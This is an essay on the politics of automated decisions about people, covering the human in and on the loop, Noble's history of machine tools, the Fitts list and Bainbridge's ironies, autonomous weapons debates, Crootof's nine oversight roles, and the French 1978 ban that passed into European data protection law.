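# Which Decisions Machines May Make: The Politics of Automation, the Human in the Loop and Personhood

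## What does it mean to say that automation is a political choice?

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use computers to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. Some countries give people a legal right to have a human take part in certain decisions. Others mainly require that decisions rest on accurate data and treat like cases alike, and generally allow a machine to make the whole decision. Disagreement over these rules is older than modern artificial intelligence and concerns simple scoring formulas as much as neural networks.

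A bank clerk opens a loan application, sees a credit score on the screen, thinks it over and refuses the loan. This is decision support, in which a computer supplies a score, ranking or recommendation and a person formally makes the decision. The clerk is a human in the loop, because a person must act before any decision takes effect.

The same bank could let its computer send the refusal while a supervisor watches the queue and can pull an application out. The refusal is then an automated decision, meaning one whose outcome a computer system produces, whatever technique it uses. The supervisor is a human on the loop, a person who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The bank could also remove the supervisor. If no person plays a real part, the refusal becomes a solely automated decision, which European data protection law restricts. European law calls the applicant the data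 subject, meaning the person the data are about. It calls the bank the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, as distinct from the firm that built it.

The applicant's income, history and score can be identical in all of these cases, and so can the letter.

### Gates and switches

Computer scientists and lawyers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" imprecisely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting cases by the human's causal role instead. The clerk's role is constitutive because the application cannot be decided until the clerk acts. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. The supervisor's role is corrective because the supervisor can intervene, but the refusal goes out on time even if the supervisor is at lunch.

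Engineers have long ranked automation on a scale of levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On that scale, the move from level 5 to level 6 is one step among several. Baum and Laux see it as a change of kind, because the human's silence blocks the decision at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

Under Baum and Laux's causal definition, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it is. A clerk who rubber-stamps, approving a machine's output without examining it, is therefore still in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this and conclude that being in the loop is a poor guide to protection. They place human oversight, the duty to have competent people monitor a system and be able to correct it, with the corrective role. A supervisor with training, time and authority may do more for the applicant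 than a clerk who must approve each decision but does not examine it.

A person's causal position also doesn't determine whose judgement they are exercising. One clerk might assess the file independently of the score, while another has read scores for so many years that their idea of a risky applicant comes from the software. Both are gates, but only the first offers much of a check. Timing also matters. A manager who audits last month's refusals can change the cut-off for next month, which Baum and Laux count as a form of being on the loop, but this does nothing for the people the bank has already refused.

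Whether the clerk takes part in the decision depends on what counts as the decision. The clerk is a necessary part of the decision to grant a loan, but gets involved only after the credit score has been produced. This distinction matters legally because the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

The same scoring software can send its results to a clerk's screen or print the letters, and nothing in it determines which the bank chooses. Laws, institutions and interests settle what a technology is for and what it may do, a process called "political construction". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that law already regularly affects whether institutions keep people in the loop or take them out.

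### Noble's machine tools

The best-known detailed case of politics shaping automation comes from metalworking. The history *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes how American industry automated its machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In the 1940s, engineers wanted a general-purpose machine to run automatically from a tape, so that a factory could switch to a new part by changing the tape. They disagreed about where the tape should come from.

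Under record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on tape, which then drove the machine through the same movements. Under numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the drawing, broke the job into steps and wrote them as numerical instructions, without a machinist taking part. Noble compares record-playback to the later player pianos, whose rolls captured a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards came from a pattern on graph paper.

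A machinist who makes the tape decides how fast to cut and in how many passes. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant with the Trades Union Congress, studied the automatic systems used in Britain and found that machinists kept their pay scale and their control of the process only where the shop used record-playback or some other manual way of programming.

By 1947, General Electric had a working record-playback system in Schenectady, New York. It reproduced a machinist's motions to within a thousandth of an inch, comparable to the template-following machines then on sale. But GE had just lost a strike to a union led by machinists. The strike closed its plants across the country in early 1946, with fifteen thousand union members out at Schenectady alone, and after about two months GE conceded a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Noble describes the following years as a campaign by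 management to regain control of the shop floor.

In that climate, a machine that depended on machinists was hard to sell. An engineer from a toolmaking firm summed up the objection as "Do what I say, not what I do." Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" After 1949, GE had a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control and stopped promoting record-playback.

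Much of this is hindsight, and some of it was recalled thirty years later. Noble's quotation from a designer of numerical control systems is better evidence because it dates from the period. The designer listed as an "unfavorable feature" of manual programming that it left sequences and speeds to the people at the machine. Noble does not present record-playback as a technology meant to benefit workers, either. Its promoters advertised it as a way to reproduce the skill of a few outstanding machinists and hire cheaper operators for the rest.

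He argues more broadly that people in power fund the options that suit them before those options are viable, but expect any other option to be viable when it is demonstrated. The Air Force, for example, paid for numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while GE's engineers ran out of funds before they could fix the faults that visitors complained about.

Those faults were real, though. Record-playback copied any error in the template, and its positioning motors added more error during both recording and playback. The controls needed about two hundred vacuum tubes. A recording could contain only cuts that a machinist could make, which ruled out the five-axis work that the Air Force was beginning to want. Noble reports all of this, and answers that over 90 percent of metalworking lay within a machinist's abilities and that more development would have fixed the other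 faults. This is plausible, since the recording method later dominated industrial robotics for years, but it was never tested because nobody finished the machine.

In December 1984 B. Kuttner, president of a tool and die firm, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument did not fit the economics of the industry. Kuttner said that 90 percent of tool and die companies had fewer than fifty employees, and that they bought numerical control because it was profitable for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Smaller batches suited handwork, and larger ones justified a dedicated machine. In such shops, Kuttner added, an experienced machinist both planned the cutting and ran the new equipment. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, disputed the numbers, citing a 1983 inventory in which plants with more than a hundred employees held 60 percent of the numerically controlled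 equipment. But Fallows also thought Noble had overstated how much automation reduces workers' skill.

Later economic history partly supports both sides. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the first MIT machines were too expensive to be commercially viable, and that early buyers were mostly aircraft makers, who earned much of their revenue from government contracts that covered their costs. This fits Noble's account. In the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers brought out cheaper, less precise versions for ordinary factories, and the technology spread widely. In American metal industries after 1970, a ten-percentage-point increase in exposure to computerised tools was associated with about 9 percent higher labour productivity and about 11 percent fewer production workers. Those productivity figures are hard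 to reconcile with the idea that the machines were only good for disciplining the workforce.

That study compares the machines with hand-operated tools, however, so it doesn't show how a fully developed record-playback system would have performed. Another of its findings is closer in spirit to Noble, because the effects of the machines still depended on workers' bargaining power. The job losses fell on workers outside unions, either because unionised firms adopted the machines more slowly or because they cut staff more gradually.

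Historians also disagreed about the book. *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the journal Technology and Culture, reports that the labour historian David Brody attacked its "dogmatism", and that Merritt Roe Smith, who admired it, complained that it set economic explanations aside in favour of social and political ones. Smith's complaint seems right. The evidence supports a more modest version of the thesis, in which managers' wish for control was one reason among several and military money sustained an expensive option until someone made it cheap.

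### Winner's bridges

The political theorist Langdon Winner used Noble's case of machine tools to argue more broadly that technical things can embody politics. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1986; earlier version in *Daedalus*, 1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. Sometimes the design of a device settles a dispute in a community. Winner also considers a stronger and more contested possibility, that some technologies require a particular political order or at least strongly favour one, as the environmentalist Denis Hayes believed of nuclear power and authoritarian government. Winner rejects the view that only the society around a machine matters, because it would mean that nobody needs to look at the machine itself.

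The best-known example is the roughly two hundred overpasses across the parkways of Long island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In Winner's account, Robert Moses, who built roads and parks across New York for half a century, had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses and the poor and Black residents who depended on buses to reach Jones Beach. The evidence for this motive is second-hand, from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which quotes a planner, Lee Koppelman, to that effect.

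In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges replies that the story "turns out to be counterfactual" and treats it as a parable that scholars have passed on because it is so persuasive. The argument that artifacts have politics is better made without the bridge story.

The argument holds without them, and Winner gives better examples. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the moulders' union at his Chicago reaper factory, and he installed untested moulding machines there at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company scrapped them after three years, by which time the union was gone. McCormick's motive, to break the union, is on record. The mechanical tomato harvester is a more useful example because it involved no plot. University of California researchers developed a machine that cost over $50,000 and made sense only on very large farms.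 The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone by the end of the 1970s. Agricultural research had favoured big growers for so long that even an invention made in good faith favoured them.

Most automated decisions about people probably resemble the harvester more than the moulding machines. A bank that buys scoring software usually wants faster and more consistent lending, and isn't necessarily trying to take anything away from applicants or clerks. Winner separates the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, and the bank makes both kinds. Its managers decide whether to score applicants by computer, and whether a refusal waits for a clerk or goes out by default. The second decision can look like a workflow detail, but it determines whether the applicant ever reaches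 a person.

### Two legal traditions

Legislatures can make that second decision instead of the bank. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares how European countries and the United States made their data protection and privacy law. Jones finds that European law gives people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law promotes full automation to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers. Jones attributes the difference to the cultures that produced the laws, and calls the European right "subtle". The contrast fits a French law of 1978 that barred computers from making certain judgements about people, and American rules that accepted statistical credit scoring.

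The contrast has become somewhat less sharp. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that American law, above all in criminal justice, is moving towards a right of the European kind. The term "full automation" can also mislead. In a separate article on law and automation, Jones argues that people and machines depend on each other and that "humans will always be in the loop". In the example of the bank with no supervisor, a person still chose the cut-off score.

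Jones's subtitle includes the phrase "computer automation and personhood". Personhood here mainly means the law's conception of the person an institution is deciding about. (Legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, is a separate idea that also applies to companies.) The two traditions differ in their conception of a loan applicant. Roughly, where the law requires a human decision, the applicant is someone who should be able to put her case to another person, and a refusal from a machine slights her even if the score was right. In the tradition that favors machines, she is someone with a claim to the same treatment as the next applicant, which a clerk might deny her.

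## How did the human in the loop become a political promise?

Lawyers and campaigners borrowed the term "human in the loop" from control engineering, where a loop is a circular flow of information. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again. If a person reads the thermometer and works the switch instead, that person is in the loop. Engineers who built such systems for aircraft and factories had to decide which parts to leave to people, and some doubted that people would make good supervisors long before legislators began to rely on human supervision.

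### The Fitts list

Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) considered four arrangements: machines could do everything, machines could do everything while people monitored them, people could perform a few critical functions within a semi-automatic system, or people could stay in charge with help from better displays and computers.

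To choose among these, the psychologists compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. For instance, an experienced controller could handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar past cases, which no machine could then do.

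Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that the psychologists who wrote it referred only to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do.

Fitts and his co-authors also distrusted the second arrangement, which is close to what engineers now call a human on the loop. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. An inattentive monitor who has to take over in an emergency won't know where the aircraft are or where they were shortly before. A pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. Fitts and his co-authors called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping someone alert, and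 concluded that as a rule machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way. People moved the traffic, and automatic equipment did most of the work of preventing collisions.

Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, predicted in the foreword that readers would dispute this conclusion and hoped that research would settle the dispute. Most later policy has instead called for people to check machines.

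Fitts came to dislike the list, and by 1962 was calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading". Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that once people are comparable to machines, a machine can replace them. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough but accurate account of how engineers divide up work, while conceding that better machines have made some of its entries outdated. Their defence seems fair for cockpits, but the list is less useful for a loan refusal because it compares only performance, and an applicant may want a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

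### Levels and ironies

The scale of automation that Baum and Laux criticise comes from a study of robot arms and sensors on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the human does all the deciding. At level 2 the computer lists the options, and at level 3 it also suggests one, which the human need not follow. Levels 5 and 6 are the approval and the veto that Baum and Laux distinguish. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 8 it reports only if the human asks. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

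A clerk who sees a recommended refusal works at about level 3. The scale records who acts and who finds out, but not whether the human can do the remaining part. By the early 1980s, this had become a practical worry. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

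The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge reasoned that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

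Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. The first operators of an automated plant learned the process by running it by hand, but later operators won't. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than an ordinary shift. And the operator needs an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build.

Watching is no easier, because people cannot attend for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The designer therefore adds an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator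 can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Not all of this carries over to decisions about people. A loan clerk rarely has only seconds to prevent a disaster. But the clerk is worse off in one respect, because plant operators usually discover a fault sooner or later, whereas an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may go away without the clerk ever learning of the mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves and ask the user for permission along the way. Users are gates, in Baum and Laux's sense, at every step, and they approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

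Bainbridge still expected people to stay in automated systems, because some operations were not worth the cost of automating and because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. The second reason is about public consent, so it holds even if the human is bad at the job.

### From spacecraft to weapons

Consent had already shaped the American space programme. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) draws on the historian David Mindell's account of the Apollo missions, in which engineers kept astronauts "in the loop" with their hands on a control stick. Mindell describes this as a serious technical philosophy that also served the political goal of showing that a skilled, self-reliant American still had a part to play, in contrast to a Soviet programme that Americans thought over-automated.

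Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In machine learning, people give feedback that a system learns from. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises an action with grave consequences. This debate did the most to turn human involvement from a design option into a demand that governments make of one another.

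In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording the department kept in its 2023 revision. A commander can exercise this judgement when deciding where and when to switch a system on, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Missile defences already worked this way. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count of more than thirty states with air, rocket and missile defences that could run autonomously under human supervision.

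Campaigners wanted something stricter. In 2013 Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition launched that year, took up the phrase. Campaigners used the word "meaningful" to rule out rubber-stamping. In their view, a soldier in the loop who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not control the attack.

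The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by proposing two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a commander would stop an attack when the enemy surrendered, a weapon that keeps firing because it cannot detect the surrender fails this condition. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

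Neither condition requires a person at the controls. The soldier with the button could fail both, while a system that runs for hours without intervention could in principle meet them. This is a gain in clarity, but it leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how an inspector would test whether a weapon responds to them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. A working draft from 2025 asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The negotiating group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument, and its mandate left open whether it would be binding. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

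The same question caused a dispute over a military contract in 2026. The defence department wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement of 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but acknowledged that they might eventually prove critical to national defence. The department replied that it did not want weapons without human involvement either, but objected to a supplier setting the terms. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

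Amodei and many of the campaigners both want a human in the loop, but they disagree about why. Amodei's reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, whereas these campaigners would object to a machine choosing whom to kill however accurate it was.

### Nine reasons to add a person

Crootof and colleagues find the same confusion throughout the law. Legislators who require a human seldom say what the human should achieve, so the three lawyers list nine purposes that a legislator might have in mind. ("Corrective" here means that the person improves the result, whether or not the decision waits for them, so it is broader than Baum and Laux's term.)

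| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, for a patient who refuses them |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot pulls out of a dive that the autopilot began |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | An official explains a refusal of parole |
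| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge passes sentence even if software predicts reoffending better |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A physician has the final say over diagnostic software |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
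| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures |

Each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it, but needn't be able to alter it. Someone whose only function is to absorb liability needs no power at all. If the bank's clerk can explain the score but not override it, the clerk may satisfy an applicant who wants reasons but can't help one whose file contains a mistake. A back-office specialist who corrects files without explaining the decisions might help the second applicant but not the first.

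The roles can also conflict. A human who makes the system less accurate might be worth having for the sake of dignity, but is much harder to defend if the purpose is to give the company someone to blame. People also disguise one role as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an interest in arguing that only they can catch the machine's errors. Crootof and colleagues don't think it shameful to protect jobs, but they want legislators to do it openly. If the real concern is accuracy, better software might improve it more cheaply than a person would, but nobody will consider that option while people present an argument about jobs as one about mistakes.

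"Humans in the Loop" calls the mistake of adding a human without thinking about the combined system the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The reasoning behind the trap comes from the Fitts list. Machines are consistent but brittle, and people are flexible but slow, so a legislator adds a person to the machine and expects the strengths of both.

Even if the two columns are accurate, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the person and the machine change each other's work. The machine can work too fast for the person to form a judgement, and the person can reintroduce the inconsistency the machine was supposed to remove. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, arises only when the two work together. Information also gets lost between them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments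 showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took actions that uncovered the core.

Driver-assistance software is a clearer example, because it can hand control to a driver too late for the driver to act. American safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. People are better than software at dealing with strange debris on a road, but they can't use that ability in less than a second. Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the whole system, for example by requiring an alert early enough for a distracted driver to look up and understand what is happening on the road. They add that, outside transport and nuclear power, legislators have ignored almost all the engineering research on this subject.

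Combining humans and machines sometimes works. For some years, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone. But because of the trap, we can't assume such a result without checking.

### Human control in European policy

Koulu makes a related complaint about the European Union. The analysis asks what policy drafters must think is wrong if they propose human control as the remedy, and applies this question to three documents from 2018 and 2019: the European Commission's AI strategy, the ethics guidelines of its expert group, and a communication that adopted much of the guidelines' text.

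The documents describe the problem differently. In the strategy, it is a lack of trust and accountability. In the guidelines, it is partly that distrustful people won't use AI and Europe will lose the benefits, and partly that AI threatens human autonomy, for which the guidelines prescribe oversight. None of the documents discusses whether an overseer can protect that autonomy, what should prompt them to intervene or what expertise they need. Koulu also observes that AI systems are the subjects of active verbs, while the people who design, buy and install them hardly appear, so the danger seems to come from the technology itself, with an unnamed human ready to contain it.

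Koulu argues that a human in the loop gives automated decisions legitimacy. People expect a legal decision to come from a person, and a human overseer meets that expectation whether or not the oversight works. Oversight is also convenient because legislators can create a right to it, and engineers can add a step to the software, without anyone having to argue about who holds power over the system. Once the idea is in a statute, lawyers debate how to apply it and have little room to ask whether it was sensible.

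Koulu's close reading of three non-binding texts is a little hard on one of them, the guidelines. They acknowledge that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and call for more testing and stricter governance where oversight is weaker. Their checklist covers who the overseer is, when that person can step in and whether there is a way to stop the system, so the drafters had evidently thought about how oversight would work. Koulu's criticism about purpose is stronger, because a checklist can establish that an overseer exists without establishing what the oversight is supposed to accomplish. This criticism became more important when the EU's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

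### Humanwashing

A more hostile version of the argument is that companies and commentators use the phrase as advertising. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) base their title on "greenwashing", which means making a product sound kinder to the environment than it is. They define humanwashing as describing a system in the best light and hiding its possible drawbacks.

Part of Wilson and colleagues' case is about the metaphor. In Sheridan's robots, information came in from sensors and instructions went back out to motors, so a human could be part of an actual circuit. In an office, being "in the loop" means only that colleagues keep you informed, and they don't normally expect you to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that talk of AI mixes the two meanings, so that a person who merely receives information sounds like a person in control. They add that most decision systems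 have no circuit, because data come in from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns to where the data came from. They make an exception for systems that learn from users' corrections, but that loop was designed to train the machine, not to provide oversight.

The point about circuits is rather literal-minded, since plenty of useful terms have drifted from their origins. Their argument about incentives is stronger. European data protection law gives some protections only where a decision is solely automated, so a company gains if it can show that a human was involved. The EU's proposed rules on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role. The evidence on performance also gives little reason to trust the label "human in the loop". In a review they cite of more than a hundred studies, combinations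 of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Wilson and colleagues do not count how often companies make empty claims of this kind, but they propose surveys and fieldwork to find out what the people "in the loop" actually do. Until then, humanwashing is a plausible suspicion, and companies have a clear motive for it. In the meantime, they advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to training a system or using it, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

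### The case for a vague standard

These critics treat vagueness as a defect, but Rebecca Crootof, one of the three lawyers behind the nine roles, had earlier defended it in the case of weapons. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she accepted that the phrase had won broad support without its supporters agreeing on what it required. But she argued that negotiators who insist on a definition first may get no agreement at all, and that a precise rule about a new technology can soon be out of date. She proposed a minimum instead. Whatever else the phrase came to mean, states should not read it in a way that weakened the protections that the law of war already gives.

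Domestic law offers some support for this. Legislatures and judges have long required "reasonable care" of drivers and doctors without listing everything it involves, and courts have filled in the details case by case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions would probably not exist if campaigners had waited for a definition before asking for meaningful control. The nine roles can help fill in details too, by giving a court or regulator questions to ask when interpreting a statute that specifies only a "human".

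The defence depends on someone having the authority to fill in the meaning. In Geneva any state can block a text, and a government that prefers "judgment" to "control" can keep its own reading indefinitely. The defence is stronger for the right to human involvement under data protection law, because an applicant whom a bank has turned down can ask a court what the words mean.

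## Why did France bar computers from judging people, and how did the rule spread?

The wording that a rejected applicant can cite in a European court derives from a French law of 1978. That law was a response to a scandal over government files, though the scandal did not involve a computer judging anyone.

### The SAFARI affair

In the early 1970s French officials planned to give each person a single identifying number for all public registers and files. They called the project SAFARI, a French acronym whose full form describes an automated system for government files and a register of people. The number would let an office combine what the state knew about someone's schooling, military service, health, taxes and work. In *Informatique et liberté* (December 1976), Vitalis mentions Orwell's Big Brother and adds that the secrecy around the project did nothing to calm people.

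In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde ran a headline that played on the project's acronym to present it as a hunt for the French. The government renamed the project. The prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without permission, and asked the justice minister to set up a commission.

The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, had already made suggestions on the subject in 1971, and the justice ministry had studied it in 1972, but the government had not decided what to do with either's work. A more dramatic bill in the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, proposed in the 1973–74 session to create a "Tribunal de l'Informatique", a computing court of four members of France's highest courts and a law professor.

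The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), whose name means "computing and freedoms", was calmer. It looked for cases in which computers had harmed people's freedom in France and found few. Private agencies offered to warn employers about suspect workers, but they did not yet use automated files. People could not see or dispute what a computer held about them, but the same was true of many paper files. The commission concluded that people feared computing more for what it might do than for what it was doing. It still wanted the government to act, because most remedies would take effect slowly and the number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974.

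The commission's description of the coming risks contains the idea behind the later ban. It observed that a computer seldom makes a mistake of its own, but cannot be surprised and so will process false data and bad reasoning. Because people believe that computers are never wrong, the results carry an authority that their users have an interest in invoking. The commission thought computers useful for preparing decisions, provided that a person then really exercised judgement, but it considered relying on them entirely to assess human situations an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic anyway, and it regarded payroll as harmless because the program applies precise rules to objective facts.

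The commission also saw that advice from a machine could displace the person who received it. It had in mind the large models that planners had begun to use for city transport and river basins. An official who cannot analyze such a model has only common sense with which to challenge it, so the specialists who built it gain much of the power. The commission wanted those specialists to disclose their data and every step of their reasoning.

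In one of the commission's examples, which resembles the loan applicant's case, a business owner is refused credit after a computer runs a program the owner does not know on data the owner could not check. The commission doubted that such a person would feel entirely free. It also wondered whether banks, which were exchanging information about bad customers faster and faster, would give those customers a second chance.

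However, the main proposals listed at the end of the commission's report don't include a ban on automated decisions. The list starts with an independent supervisory body and includes a right for people to see and criticise the data held on them. A 2018 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, traces the 1978 law to the linking of files and to this commission. That explains why France passed a data protection law, but not why the law included the ban, since SAFARI would have linked files without deciding anything about the people in them.

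### The word "sole"

Under Article 2 of the government's bill of August 1976, no court or administrative decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based solely on automated processing. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) collects this text and its successors.

Parliament extended the ban to private decisions, so it covered banks and employers as well as tax offices. It also wrote a separate sentence for courts that left out the word "sole". A bank could still use a computer's profile of an applicant if its decision had some other basis too, but a court could not base a judgement of someone's behaviour on such a profile at all. The law therefore barred decision support in court as well as automated decisions. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the version that the upper house passed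 on 17 November, already contained the stricter sentence. The sentence remained through two more readings in each house and a joint committee, and it is in the final text that the Sénat published after the vote of 21 December.

Djeffal rightly describes these changes as a substantial widening of the ban, but Parliament also added a condition that narrowed it. Under the 1978 law, the ban applied only if the processing produced a definition of the person's "profile or personality". A machine that recorded when civil servants arrived and cut their pay for lateness might have broken the 1976 wording, since lateness is behaviour, but the 1978 ban would probably not have covered it, because the machine would not have defined anyone's personality.

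The new condition fits the preceding Article 1, which requires computing to serve every citizen and forbids it to harm human identity, human rights, privacy, or individual and public freedoms. The law dates from 6 January 1978. The supervisory body that the commission had wanted, now known as the CNIL, took office that December, and the law came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980).

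### A future that legislators imagined

Jacques Thyraud gave the reasons for the ban in a 1977 report for the Senate's law committee, which Djeffal summarises. One fear was that decisions would lose their "humane character". Another was a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where somebody has to interpret the law. Thyraud acknowledged that human decisions were "fallible", so the case for keeping people did not depend on their being more accurate than computers. French legislators had also heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and did not want them in France.

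The fear about "humane character" concerns what the law owes the person being judged, which fits Jones's view that European law protects dignity. The fear of a flight from responsibility concerns the official, who can point at the screen when asked for reasons. This second fear is closer to what Crootof and colleagues call the accountability role, and a legislator could share it without holding any view about dignity.

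The Communist group in the Senate shared the governing parties' worry about descriptions of people produced by computers. In the group's rival bill, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*, Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977) warned of a police state and of a stereotyped image of a person created by the computer alone.

None of these politicians was reacting to a French system that judged people. Djeffal distinguishes the fear of the database, which concerned a current project, from the fear of automated decisions, which concerned a distant scenario. This makes Article 2 unusual, because lawmakers normally regulate a technology after it has caused trouble. Acting early probably made the ban easier to pass, since few French businesses can have depended on automated judgements in 1977. But it also meant that lawmakers had to guess what trouble the technology would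 cause. Outside the courts, Parliament guarded against machines that replaced the decision-maker, but did much less about machines that only advised a busy clerk. Its guess about the courts was better, since the modern debate about algorithms, which began some forty years later, centred at first on software that predicts reoffending for American judges.

### From Paris to Brussels

The rule remained largely French for more than a decade. In January 1981 the Council of Europe, an organisation of states separate from the European Union, concluded Convention 108, the first international treaty on data protection. It contained nothing on automated decisions, and very few countries addressed them in their own data protection laws.

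The European Commission changed this in 1990, when it proposed a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation. The draft gave people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. The wording is nearly a translation of the French sentence on administrative and private decisions, and neither allowed exceptions. The draft left out the stricter French sentence about courts.

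The French text prohibited such decisions whether or not anybody complained. The Commission's draft instead listed the rule among the rights of the data subject, and a right can be something that a person has to claim. A company that breaks such a rule risks little if most of the people affected never object. Legal commentators were still arguing in 2020 over whether the modern version was a prohibition or a right.

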